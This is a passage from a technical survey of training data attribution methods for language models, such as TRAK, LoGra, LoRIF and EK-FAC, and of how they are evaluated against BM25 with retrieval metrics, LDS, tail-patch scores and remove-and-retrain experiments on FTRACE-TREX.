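EK-FAC still needs the full gradient of every document it scores. *TRAK* instead compresses the gradients. It multiplies each one by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, φ, in a way that roughly preserves the inner products between gradients. Its score for a single model is

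TRAK(z, q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p(z))

The rows of Φ are the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and p(z) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output for z. *TRAK* derives this score by treating the network as linear in its parameters near the trained model, which turns it into a logistic regression with gradients as inputs. *TRAK* then takes an existing statistical formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression and drops two parts that made little difference in practice. The result is also the influence function with the Gauss–Newton matrix in the compressed space.

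The full version of *TRAK* then averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, because two runs on identical data can produce different models. Finally, it shrinks all scores towards zero and sets the smallest to zero. Training several copies of a large language model takes too much compute, so *TRAK* can also use checkpoints from a single run. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* evaluates the single-model score.

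LoGra compresses each layer's gradient with two random matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. The two matrices need 61,440 entries in total to compress a 768-by-3,072 gradient to 16 by 16, whereas a single matrix producing the same 256 numbers would need about 600 million. LoGra then inverts an approximate Hessian for each layer in the compressed space.

TrackStar also uses two-sided compression. It multiplies the compressed gradients of the query and the document by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix of the average products of pairs of gradient coordinates, and then takes the cosine between the results. Multiplying both gradients by R^(−1/2) has the same effect as putting R⁻¹ between them. R can include gradients from queries as well as from training documents. Chang and colleagues stored compressed gradients for whole candidate collections, up to an English web corpus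 of 365 million passages, and scored every candidate exactly. Some earlier gradient-based studies had preselected documents by word matching, as Grosse and colleagues did for part of their search. The gradients can then only reorder the documents that text search has already found.

Storage is then the main limit. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) report that LoGra took 211 seconds on 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, with 96% of that time going to loading gradients. Their method, LoRIF, stores each compressed gradient as the product of two thin matrices. In the simplest case, a 256-by-256 table of 65,536 numbers becomes two lists of 256. LoRIF also keeps only the leading directions of the curvature, and it did the same job in 7 seconds. Both steps lose information, but they make it practical to compress the gradients less severely at the start, which they found improves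 the scores more than storing each gradient precisely. They ran LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

| Method | Gradients it compares | Curvature correction | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | Full | None | None |
| Grad-Cos | Full | None | Unit length |
| TracIn | Full, at several checkpoints | None | Learning rate |
| EK-FAC | Full, layer by layer | Two tables per layer, with a correction | None |
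| TRAK | Randomly compressed as a whole | Gauss–Newton in the compressed space | 1 − p |
| LoGra | Compressed from two sides, per layer | One inverse per layer | None |
| TrackStar | Compressed from two sides, per layer | R⁻¹, per layer | Unit length |
| LoRIF | As LoGra, stored as thin matrices | Leading directions only, per layer | None |

### Other routes to the effect of retraining

Unrolling methods follow the training run itself instead of assuming that it ended at a minimum. SOURCE divides training into segments. For a direction with curvature μ, it replaces the influence function's factor 1/μ with

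(1 − (1 − η × μ)^T) / μ

where T is the number of training steps in the segment. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a direction with curvature 1 gets a factor of 1.00, the same as 1/μ. A direction with curvature 0.001 gets about 10, compared with 1,000 from the undamped influence function, because 1,000 steps don't get far along such a flat direction. SOURCE therefore behaves like an influence function where the loss is steep and like TracIn where it is flat.

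MAGIC goes further and differentiates through every step of the training run. Sindlinger and colleagues note that both methods may match retraining more closely but scale poorly to many queries.

Bayesian influence functions sample many parameter settings near the finished model, favouring those with low training loss, instead of inverting a Hessian. They then compute the covariance between the document's loss and the query's loss across these settings, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. Near a well-behaved minimum, this covariance is proportional to the ordinary influence function. The drawback is that the method must recompute every document's loss at each sampled setting.

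### The embedding similarity inside a gradient score

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a table of weights W to give an output h = Wa. For a single token, let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then dᵢ × aⱼ, so the layer's whole gradient is the table daᵀ. The inner product of two such tables, for a query token and a document token, is

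sum over i and j of: dᵢ(q) × aⱼ(q) × dᵢ(z) × aⱼ(z) = (a(q) · a(z)) × (d(q) · d(z))

The score is therefore the product of two similarities. The input activations a(q) and a(z) are hidden states or vectors computed from hidden states, so their inner product is an embedding similarity. The other factor compares how the two tokens would change the layer's output.

For example, suppose a model knows only two words, "Warsaw" and "Kraków". At its output layer, d is the model's probabilities minus the correct answer, which is (1, 0) for "Warsaw" and (0, 1) for "Kraków". The query's hidden state is (2, 1) and its correct answer is "Warsaw", to which the model gives a probability of 0.9, so d(q) = (−0.1, 0.1). Two training sentences begin "Poland's capital city is", with a hidden state of (2, 2) and a probability of 0.8 for "Warsaw". One continues with "Warsaw" and the other with "Kraków".

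| Training sentence ends with | a(q) · a(z) | d(z) | d(q) · d(z) | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | 6 | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| "Kraków" | 6 | (0.8, −0.8) | −0.16 | −0.96 |

Multiplying out the full tables for the "Warsaw" sentence gives the same 0.24. The output gradients separate the sentences by giving the false one a negative score. The hidden states at this position can't separate them, because the model hasn't processed the last word yet. In a real output layer, a is the final hidden state, which is the vector that RepSim uses. Grad-Dot there is therefore RepSim's inner product multiplied by a comparison of the model's errors.

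In the first layer, the same product amounts to word matching. A language model's first layer is a table with one vector per token, and its input marks which token is present. The activation similarity is therefore 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. Two texts with no tokens in common get a first-layer score of zero, unless the model also uses this table to produce its output, as some do.

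For longer texts, the gradient is a sum over tokens, so the inner product multiplies activation similarity by output-gradient similarity for every pair of query and document tokens and adds up the results. Activations also carry context from earlier tokens, so a token's share of the score doesn't show what deleting that token alone would do. Curvature corrections change the two similarities but don't necessarily remove them. For example, K-FAC without damping rescales the activations with one matrix and the output gradients with another, so each token pair still contributes a product of two similarities.

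Plain similarity doesn't use output gradients or curvature, so testing a gradient method fairly against RepSim or BM25 would mean looking for cases where those change the ranking.

### Why confident predictions almost vanish

Output gradients also weight tokens by how badly the model predicts them. The cross-entropy loss on a token with probability p is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to p is −1/p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)), whose derivative is −1 / (p × (1 − p)). Both losses depend on the parameters only through p, so by the chain rule

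gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.01, so the cross-entropy gradient is one hundredth as long as the log-odds gradient. If the two-word model had given "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99 in the first training sentence instead of 0.8, the sentence's score would have dropped from 0.24 to 0.012. With negative log-odds for the training sentence, the score is 1.2 at either probability.

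When the answer is a single token, the query's own factor multiplies every document's score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Inside a document, the factor differs from token to token. In a sentence about Poland's capital, a well-trained model may give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99 and an unfamiliar surname 0.05. Cross-entropy weights each token by one minus its probability, so the surname gets 95 times the weight of "Warsaw" (0.95 against 0.01).

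*TRAK* computes its gradients from log-odds, then multiplies by 1 − p to return to cross-entropy. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* omits that multiplication and also applies negative log-odds to each token in other methods. This improved its results both for finding evidence and for retraining after removing it.

This departs from the influence function, because the model was trained on cross-entropy. In Koh and Liang's digit classifier, the same factor was necessary because leaving it out greatly overestimated the influence of many training images that the model already classified well. One possible explanation is that a small classifier at its minimum has gradients that reflect how much each example still matters, whereas a language model that has learned a fact thoroughly has tiny gradients on every document that states it. The language model's gradients at the end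 of training are then little help in identifying which documents it learned from. That would explain why a less faithful formula can work better, though using one also makes the scores harder to defend as estimates of a particular quantity.

### Averaging over tokens and scaling to unit length

A document's loss is usually the average over its tokens, so its score is also an average, and low-scoring tokens dilute high-scoring ones as they do in mean pooling. Suppose a 300-token article has one token that scores 6 and 299 that score 0. Its average is 0.02, so it would rank below a ten-token distractor whose tokens each score 0.1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* proposes averaging only the highest-scoring tokens. With the top ten, the article scores 0.6 and the distractor still scores 0.1. However, there is no obvious way to choose how many tokens to keep without examples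 whose correct documents are already known.

Summing instead of averaging creates the opposite problem, because long documents tend to have long gradients. Any document with an unusually long gradient can also rank near the top for many unrelated queries. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore scale all gradients to unit length, as TrackStar and Grad-Cos do.

Scaling discards the gradient's size, which the influence function depends on. With a query gradient of (1, 1), a document with gradient (0.01, 0.01) has an inner product of 0.02 and a cosine of 1, while one with gradient (3, 1) has an inner product of 4 and a cosine of 0.89. The cosine ranks the first document higher, although removing it would change almost nothing. Scaling also cancels any factor that multiplies the whole document's gradient, so cross-entropy and negative log-odds give the same cosine for a one-token document. In longer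 documents, scaling doesn't change the imbalance between tokens, so the surname still outweighs "Warsaw" by 95 to 1.

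## How a comparison is scored

Researchers score attribution methods in two ways. They can compare a method's ranking with documents known to be evidence for an output, which tests how well the method finds supporting documents. They can also retrain the model on changed data and check whether the output changes as the scores predicted, which tests influence. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, so the claim that it beats BM25 means little unless readers know which measure was used.

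### Finding known evidence

Suppose that, for the Warsaw query, annotators have marked three documents in a collection of 1,000 as stating the fact. A method ranks these documents, called proponents, 2nd, 5th and 40th.

Recall at k is the share of the proponents that appear in the top k, so recall at 5 is 2/3 here, or 0.67. Precision at k is the share of the top k that are proponents, so precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.40. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the highest-ranked proponent, or 0.50 here. Mean reciprocal rank averages this over queries. If two other queries have their highest-ranked proponents at positions 1 and 10, the mean is (0.50 + 1 + 0.10) / 3, or 0.53. This measure depends only on the first proponent in each ranking, so moving the third one up from 40th to 3rd place would not change it.

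*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* sets k to the number of proponents, N, and calls the result Recall@N. In the example, Recall@N is 0.33 because the top three documents include one of the three proponents. The paper also reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen proponent ranks above a randomly chosen other document. AUC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 0.99 in the example, where only 41 of the 2,991 pairs are in the wrong order. A method can therefore have a nearly perfect AUC even if most proponents are missing from the top few documents, which are the ones people are likely to read.

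All these figures depend on how the benchmark is built. If a query has 1,000 proponents, recall at 10 can't exceed 1%, and if it has only one, precision at 10 can't exceed 10%. A random ranking puts a single proponent in the top ten half the time when there are 20 candidates, but only 1% of the time when there are 1,000.

Retrieval tests need no retraining, but they need complete annotations, because a method is marked wrong for retrieving a page that states the fact if nobody annotated that page.

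### Removing one document

Leave-one-out retraining measures a document's influence directly, by comparing a model trained on the full corpus with one trained on everything except that document. Doing this for every document in a corpus of a million would take a million and one training runs, so researchers who use it test a sample of documents and correlate the measured effects with a method's scores.

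Two training runs on identical data also give different losses, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random. If deleting a document raises the loss by 0.002, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the experiment would need about 5,000 runs with the document and 5,000 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error.

Real effects can be just as hard to detect. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) measured leave-one-out effects with different starting parameters and found average correlations below 0.05 between the sets of measurements. Changing only the order of the training data gave correlations of about 0.11 at most. Such results limit how well any attribution method can score, because no method can match measurements that don't match each other.

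Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of one image can be distinguished from this noise. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, ten times with each training image and ten times without it, and used the last five checkpoints of every run. With random starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. Pure noise would give an average of about 0.5. When only the order of the data varied, the average fell to 0.025 for the digits but stayed at 0.49 for the photographs. They found that some pairs of training and test images have a stable effect, but such pairs are rare, and they advise trusting attribution scores only for those pairs.

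Giving both runs the same starting parameters and data order may not be enough to isolate the effect of deleting a document. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared pairs of runs that differed only in a slight change to a single starting weight. Even after short training, the two networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions. Deleting a document also disturbs training, so two runs that share every seed can diverge for reasons unrelated to the document's content.

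Averaging over many paired runs recovers some of the signal. Li and colleagues, who introduced LoRIF, trained GPT-2-small on 1,024 text sequences and on 50 versions of that set with one sequence missing. They repeated this with 50 seeds, which took 2,550 runs. The effects of removing a sequence, averaged over seeds, had a mean rank correlation of 0.40 with LoRIF's scores and 0.36 with LoGra's. In a set this small, though, each sequence matters far more than a document does in a real pretraining corpus.

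The noise also matters when people act on the scores, because deleting data that looked unimportant in one run may hurt the next. *f-INE* (2025) points out this risk and proposes treating influence as a hypothesis test across runs.

### Removing many documents

In remove-and-retrain, each method ranks the training examples, and the researcher deletes the top-ranked ones and retrains the model. Accuracy should fall most for the method that picked the most influential examples. Deleting more examples at once makes the effect larger. The test needs one training run for each combination of method, removal size and seed. If every query gets its own deletion, the number of runs is multiplied by the number of queries.

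This measure uses only the top of the ranking, which is the part an investigator would read. It also does not test whether the scores have the right size or sign.

Redundant documents can still hide each other's effect. If 40 pages state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and the experiment deletes ten, the model may still learn the fact from the other 30, and a perfect attribution method would score no better than random selection. Testing several removal sizes helps, since the effect may appear only when nearly all the pages are gone.

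Deletion also shortens training. Li and colleagues deleted up to 25% of a corpus of 232,585 text blocks and kept the number of passes over the data fixed, so the models took fewer training steps. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Deleting the 25% of blocks that LoRIF ranked highest raised perplexity by 13.1 compared with a model trained on everything, and deleting LoGra's top 25% raised it by 12.7. Both figures include the effect of shorter training, as they note, but the difference between them doesn't, because both models took the same number of steps. Deleting the 25% that LoRIF ranked lowest reduced perplexity by 4.2 despite the shorter training, so the ranking carried information. When they deleted only 128 blocks, however, ten queries and three seeds were too few to tell the two methods apart.

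### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* introduced, tests whether a method can predict the results of training on random parts of the data. It takes four steps:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, typically half its size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query, for example the probability of "Warsaw". Repeat with several seeds and average.
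3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the documents in it.
4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the sums and the recorded outputs.

For subsets S₁ to Sₘ, the formula is

LDS(q) = Spearman correlation between [output on q after training on Sⱼ] and [sum over z in Sⱼ of: score(z, q)]

The final figure is the average over queries. Take a training set of four documents, to which a method gives the scores A = 5, B = 3, C = 1 and D = −2. Five subsets of two documents might produce these results:

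| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank of sum | Probability of "Warsaw" | Rank of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 0.85 | 1 |
| B, C | 4 | 3 | 0.55 | 4 |
| A, D | 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 3 |
| C, D | −1 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |

When no ranks are tied, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m × (m² − 1)). Four of the five ranks differ by 1, so the LDS is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80. If the model trained on A and C had given "Warsaw" a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.85, perhaps because of a different seed, the LDS would have been 0.90.

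According to *TRAK*, a usable estimate requires training 100 to 500 models. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2-small models on each of 100 subsets, or 500 in all. Researchers can use the same models to test any number of methods and queries, so adding BM25 to the comparison takes no further training. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses LDS because thousands of leave-one-out runs would take too much compute.

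LDS is less exposed to seed noise than leave-one-out retraining because two random halves of a corpus differ in a great many documents, but the noise still lowers it. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the size of this reduction. Let λ be the variance in output between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and let R be the number of seeds for each subset. Then

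measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

This holds for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and the Spearman version shrinks in much the same way. Their median values of λ give the following results:

| Model and data | λ | Share of the true correlation left with one seed | With five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |
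| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |

The two language models started from pretrained parameters and the image model from random ones, which may explain much of the difference. For any one query, noise shrinks every method's score by about the same factor, so in a large test it should rarely change which of two methods scores higher. But it makes their scores look closer together and makes scores hard to compare between papers that used different numbers of seeds.

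Using few subsets also lowers the score. If the true Spearman correlation were 0.50 and the data were normally distributed, the formula that Vary and colleagues use implies an average score of 0.42 with five subsets and almost 0.50 with 100. They correct for both kinds of error. In their tests, two seeds per subset with these corrections reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

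The attribution scores can be noisy too, because they depend on which trained model the gradients come from. Averaging them over several models often raises the LDS. A gradient method averaged over ten models therefore has an advantage over RepSim computed from one, and a paper that compares them should report how many models each method used.

LDS also assumes that the effects of documents add up. Influence functions make the same assumption because they use a first-order approximation, as *TRAK* explains. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample with four groups of training data. Suppose groups 1 and 2 both state that the largest pyramid is in Giza, groups 3 and 4 both state that Giza is in Egypt, and the model can name the country only if it has seen at least one group from each pair. The groups play equivalent roles, so a reasonable method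 gives them equal scores. Adding those scores predicts the same result for training on groups 1 and 2 as for training on groups 1 and 3, but only the model trained on groups 1 and 3 can answer. Leave-one-out retraining would give all four groups a score of zero.

The test can also miss an effect when several documents support the same answer. A random half of the corpus leaves out all of them about one time in eight if there are three, but only about one time in a thousand if there are ten. With 100 subsets, every model will probably be trained on at least one of the ten, in which case the experiment can't show whether the answer depended on them.

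### The tail-patch score

The tail-patch score doesn't require retraining. The researcher trains the finished model for one more step on a method's top-ranked examples and records how much the probability of the query's answer rises. If the probability of "Warsaw" rises from 0.60 to 0.63, the score is 3 percentage points. The researcher then restores the original parameters for the next query. Li and colleagues put all the top examples into a single step, whereas Chang and colleagues, who proposed the measure, take a separate step for each example and average the results.

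The measure takes little compute, so it can be used on models that nobody outside a large company could retrain. But it shows how a document would change the finished model, which may differ from how the document changed it during training. If the model learned a fact from a page early on and now predicts that page almost perfectly, another training step on the page changes very little. A step on a travel guide to Warsaw could also raise the probability of "Warsaw" even though the model never trained on the guide before. When the model is already confident, the probability can rise only slightly. For example, a probability of 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01.

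Step size also matters. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original training settings for models trained on thousands of processors, so they tuned the learning rate and batch size by hand.

Almost any fluent text might raise the probability of an answer slightly, so the score needs a random baseline. *STRIDE* (2026) reports the change after a step on the selected examples minus the change after a step on random ones. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) found that every method it tested chose examples that scored higher than random ones. It also checked the measure against models retrained from scratch without the top-ranked examples, which supports the measure more strongly than the random baseline alone.

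### Does the tail-patch score agree with LDS?

Li and colleagues compared the tail-patch score with LDS on GPT-2-small, where computing both was feasible. The two scores had a nearly linear relationship across methods and settings, with RepSim as the main exception. They conclude that the tail-patch score can replace LDS for models too large to retrain. They suspect that RepSim differs because the examples with similar hidden states aren't necessarily the ones that would produce the largest parameter updates.

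This is good evidence for using the tail-patch score to choose between gradient methods, but weaker evidence for using it to compare them with other kinds of methods. Many of the points on the line come from closely related methods, such as LoGra and LoRIF with different amounts of compression, and a method that loses information through compression should do worse on both measures. The comparison did not include BM25 or separate text encoders, so we can't tell from it whether they would lie near the line.

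The tail-patch score may also favour gradient methods, because Grad-Dot estimates the effect of one small training step, which is close to what the score measures. This advantage isn't guaranteed, since the estimate is rough for steps of a realistic size. On OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, Grad-Dot scored 0.41 percentage points, LoGra 0.55 and RepSim 0.14. RepSim's low score alone doesn't show that the examples it found had little effect on training.

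RepSim still did poorly when judged by retraining, with an LDS of 0.01 on GPT-2-small compared with 0.39 for EK-FAC. But LDS also puts similarity scores at a disadvantage, because it adds up the scores of half the corpus. For example, a corpus of 232,000 documents might contain ten relevant ones that have a cosine of 0.9 with the query, while the rest average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Across random halves, the unrelated documents would move the sum about 25 times as much as the ten relevant ones. A similarity method could therefore rank all ten relevant documents first and still get an LDS near zero.

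*TRAK* sets its smallest scores to zero, and an embedding baseline should get the same treatment. Remove-and-retrain is probably the fairest test for BM25 and embedding similarity, because a method needs only a good list of top-ranked examples to do well on it.

### A fair design

A comparison should give every method the same candidate documents. If a gradient method only reorders BM25's top thousand pages, part of its result comes from BM25. The methods should also have the same removal budget, preferably in words as well as documents, because a method that favours long pages would otherwise delete more text. When an experiment deletes documents for many queries at once, the queries' lists will overlap, so deleting the top ten for each query would remove different totals for different methods. To keep the totals equal, the experiment can take documents from each query's list in turn until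 the total reaches the budget.

The comparison should include BM25 and at least one strong text encoder. It also needs two kinds of control: models retrained with nothing removed, and models retrained after deleting the same number of random documents. The invented results below show why. The researchers start with 100 facts that the original model answered correctly, and delete 500 documents in every condition except the first.

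| Documents removed before retraining | Facts still correct | Drop from the original model | Drop beyond random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 12 | – |
| 500 at random | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| BM25's top 500 | 76 | 24 | 10 |
| Text encoder's top 500 | 74 | 26 | 12 |
| Gradient method's top 500 | 70 | 30 | 16 |

Without the controls, the gradient method appears to have found documents responsible for 30 of the 100 facts. But retraining alone accounts for 12 of the 30 lost facts, and having less data accounts for another two, so the choice of documents accounts for 16. Leaving out the controls also makes the methods look more alike. The gradient method's effect is 1.25 times BM25's when measured against the original model, but 1.6 times when measured against random removal.

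The original model scores 100% because of how the researchers chose the facts. It got some of them right by chance, so a new run on the same data will miss some of these and get other facts right.

Every condition, including the controls, needs several seeds. The removal experiment in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses eight. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the 6-point gap between BM25 and the gradient method has a standard error of 5.7 points with one run each, so it could easily be due to chance. With eight runs each, the standard error falls to 2 points. Testing the three methods and random removal at three budgets with eight seeds, plus eight runs with nothing removed, would take 104 training runs. That is practical for fine-tuning a small language model but not for pretraining a large one.

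## The FTRACE-TREX benchmark, where finding the evidence and changing the model come apart

FTRACE-TREX is the benchmark of real facts on which BM25 beat the attribution methods in 2022. Researchers used it for remove-and-retrain experiments in 2023 and October 2026, and the methods ranked in a different order in those experiments.

### How the benchmark labels evidence

To test whether a method can find the source of a fact, researchers need to know the source beforehand. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on sentences with known facts, then looked only at facts the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The model probably learned those facts from the fine-tuning sentences that state them, so the benchmark counts those sentences as proponents.

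The sentences come from TREx, a collection of Wikipedia-based abstracts with labels for the facts in each sentence. Each label has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland). The model learns to fill in a missing subject or object, so "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" gives two training examples, one without "Warsaw" and one without "Poland". The full set has 1,560,453 examples. The 31,479 queries are short template sentences about the same facts, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___", with the answer "BBC". The average query has 83 proponents, counting each blanked version of a sentence separately.

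The labelling is partly automatic, so it contains errors, and it mostly covers literal statements. For example, a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu is good evidence that he was born in Hawaii, but the benchmark would not normally count it as a proponent.

### BM25's lead in 2022

Akyürek and colleagues used mT5-base, a multilingual language model with 580 million parameters. The right answer was among its top three guesses for 24% of queries before fine-tuning and 47% afterwards. For the main comparison, they drew three samples of 200 queries whose right answer was outside the top three before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards.

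Scoring all 1.56 million examples with gradients would have taken too much computation, so each method ranked only a few hundred candidates per query. The candidates were all the proponents, BM25's top 100, 100 examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 random examples. Leaving out wrong documents can only raise a method's score, so the attribution methods' scores are upper limits. BM25's score is exact because the candidates include its whole top 100.

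The researchers also tuned the attribution methods more than BM25. For TracIn, they tried different layers, scaled the gradients to unit length and adjusted them to match the optimizer's steps. Without the unit-length scaling, the mean reciprocal rank of the version that used pretraining checkpoints fell by 0.33, a large drop. For embedding similarity, they tried hidden states from different layers of the studied model.

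| Method | Mean reciprocal rank, fine-tuned model | Mean reciprocal rank, pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| BM25 (uses no model) | 0.78 | 0.78 |

BM25 led the best alternative by about 0.10 and was better at putting a proponent in first place. It was no better at getting proponents into the top ten: its recall at 10 was 60.9%, compared with 61.7% for the combined score from the fine-tuned model.

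One of TracIn's errors was to retrieve sentences that matched only part of a name. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" (the piano), BM25's top three results all came from a sentence about the composer Kenneth Leighton and a piece he wrote for piano. TracIn returned sentences about a man who went to Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Bray and a church on Leighton Road. TracIn worked best with gradients from the model's first layer. Comparing those gradients is close to matching words, so TracIn may have been doing a worse version of what BM25 does.

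### Was saturation to blame?

The paper's main explanation for TracIn's weakness was saturation. If the model had almost learned a fact in pretraining, the fine-tuning gradients are little help in tracing where the fact came from. This was a risk with mT5, because its pretraining data included all of Wikipedia. Even when the model's first guess was wrong, it may have given the right answer nearly as high a probability. Similar sentences in the pretraining data could also have spread the influence over so many documents that each one's share was tiny.

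Two results fit this explanation. TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining than with checkpoints from fine-tuning. It also did better on FTRACE-SYNTH, a companion benchmark of invented facts, where its mean reciprocal rank was 1.00, compared with 0.88 for BM25. But FTRACE-SYNTH both used facts that were new to the model and gave each entity several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", which BM25 can't match to each other. The result therefore doesn't show how much of TracIn's trouble on real facts came from saturation.

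Another result in the paper suggests that saturation isn't the whole explanation. Akyürek and colleagues also tested facts that mT5 had learned during pretraining, for which fine-tuning gradients should be least useful. On those facts, TracIn scored 0.64 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 0.54 with pretraining checkpoints. They warn against comparing these facts with the ones learned in fine-tuning, because the facts learned in pretraining have 2.5 times as many proponents, but the two TracIn scores here are for the same facts.

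These are results for early methods, because the researchers ruled out Hessian-based influence functions as too costly.

### Removing the evidence in 2023

*TRAK* reports a similar comparison on mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter version of the model. TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, above TracIn's 0.09 but below BM25's 0.77.

The researchers then took 50 facts the model had answered correctly and fine-tuned new models on three smaller training sets. One lacked the documents TRAK ranked highest for those facts, another lacked BM25's top-ranked documents, and the third lacked all the annotated proponents. Averaged over eight models, accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 34% without TRAK's documents, 10% without BM25's and 12% without the proponents.

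Removing the proponents did about a third as much damage as removing TRAK's documents, though it should have done the most because it left the training set with almost no direct statement of any of the 50 facts. The paper therefore concludes that TRAK's low retrieval score is an artefact of the benchmark, not a flaw in the method.

This is a reasonable conclusion about influence, because the model's answers evidently depended more on other sentences than on the annotated ones. But BM25 was still much better at the original task of finding sentences that state the fact.

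### The 2026 rerun

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports a rerun on mT5-small with tighter controls. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the queries from 10.7% to 33.7%, and the model went from wrong to right on 8,437 facts. The researchers picked 50 at random from those the model already got right halfway through fine-tuning.

The 50 facts had 11,522 proponents in total, or about 230 each, far more than the benchmark's average of 83. For every method, the researchers removed 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 documents, taking the next document from each fact's list in turn until they reached that number. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on the remaining documents, using eight seeds for each gradient-based selection. For BM25 and the proponents, they reused earlier runs, which had three seeds for the largest removal and only one or two for the smaller ones.

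They also fine-tuned models with nothing removed, using the same eight seeds. These controls got 86% of the 50 facts right on average, ranging from 80% to 92%. The table gives the drop in accuracy relative to the controls, in percentage points, with one standard error.

| Documents removed | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Share of proponents in the largest removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
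| Grad-Dot, published | 3 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | 7 ± 3 | 8% |
| Grad-Dot, negative log-odds | 8 ± 2 | 22 ± 2 | 22 ± 3 | 17% |
| TRAK, published | 9 ± 3 | 10 ± 2 | 8 ± 2 | 13% |
| TRAK, negative log-odds | 13 ± 3 | 28 ± 2 | 40 ± 4 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, published | 13 ± 1 | 25 ± 2 | 30 ± 2 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, negative log-odds | 18 ± 2 | 28 ± 2 | 44 ± 2 | 27% |
| BM25 | 3 ± 1 | 5 ± 1 | 15 ± 5 | 76% |
| Annotated proponents | 4 (one seed) | 4 ± 4 | 9 ± 3 | 100% |

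At the largest budget, BM25's selection contained an average of 76% of a fact's proponents, and removing that selection caused a 15-point drop. The published version of EK-FAC selected only 17% of the proponents, but removing its selection caused a 30-point drop. Scoring the training documents with negative log-odds instead of cross-entropy increased the drop to 44 points for EK-FAC and 40 for TRAK. By comparison, removing every proponent caused a drop of only 9 points.

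The gap between EK-FAC and BM25 is probably real. With the published version, it is 15 points at the largest budget, with a standard error of about 5.4, and EK-FAC is also well ahead at both smaller budgets. The gap between BM25 and the proponents is 6 points with a standard error of nearly 6, so there is no good evidence that removing BM25's selection does more damage than removing the annotated evidence. These standard errors are rough estimates because they come from only two or three runs.

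These standard errors account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of facts. Each of the 50 facts counts for 2 points, so a different sample of 50 could give noticeably different drops.

The advantage of negative log-odds is clearer, because the researchers could compare both versions of each method at the same eight seeds. It added 32 ± 3 points for TRAK, 15 ± 1 for EK-FAC and 16 ± 3 for Grad-Dot. The researchers got the idea of using it throughout from tests on their own synthetic benchmark, so this result checks the idea on new data. Their other proposal, to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens, made little difference here, raising EK-FAC's largest drop from 44 to 46 points.

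### Why published TRAK did worse this time

At the largest budget, published TRAK caused an 8-point drop and BM25 a 15-point drop, though the difference was not statistically clear. At the two smaller budgets, TRAK's drops were 5 or 6 points larger than BM25's, about twice the standard error. Removing TRAK's first 2,000 documents caused as large a drop as removing all 11,522.

The two experiments differ in several ways:

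| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models behind TRAK's scores | Ten, trained on random subsets | One |
| Tokens in the loss | The whole target, including format markers | The answer only |
| Baseline for the drop | The original model, counted as 100% correct | Retrained models with nothing removed, 86% correct |
| Documents removed | Each fact's top 500, so totals vary by method | The same total for every method |
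| Drop for published TRAK | 34 | 8 |
| Drop for BM25 | 10 | 15 |
| Drop for the proponents | 12 | 9 |

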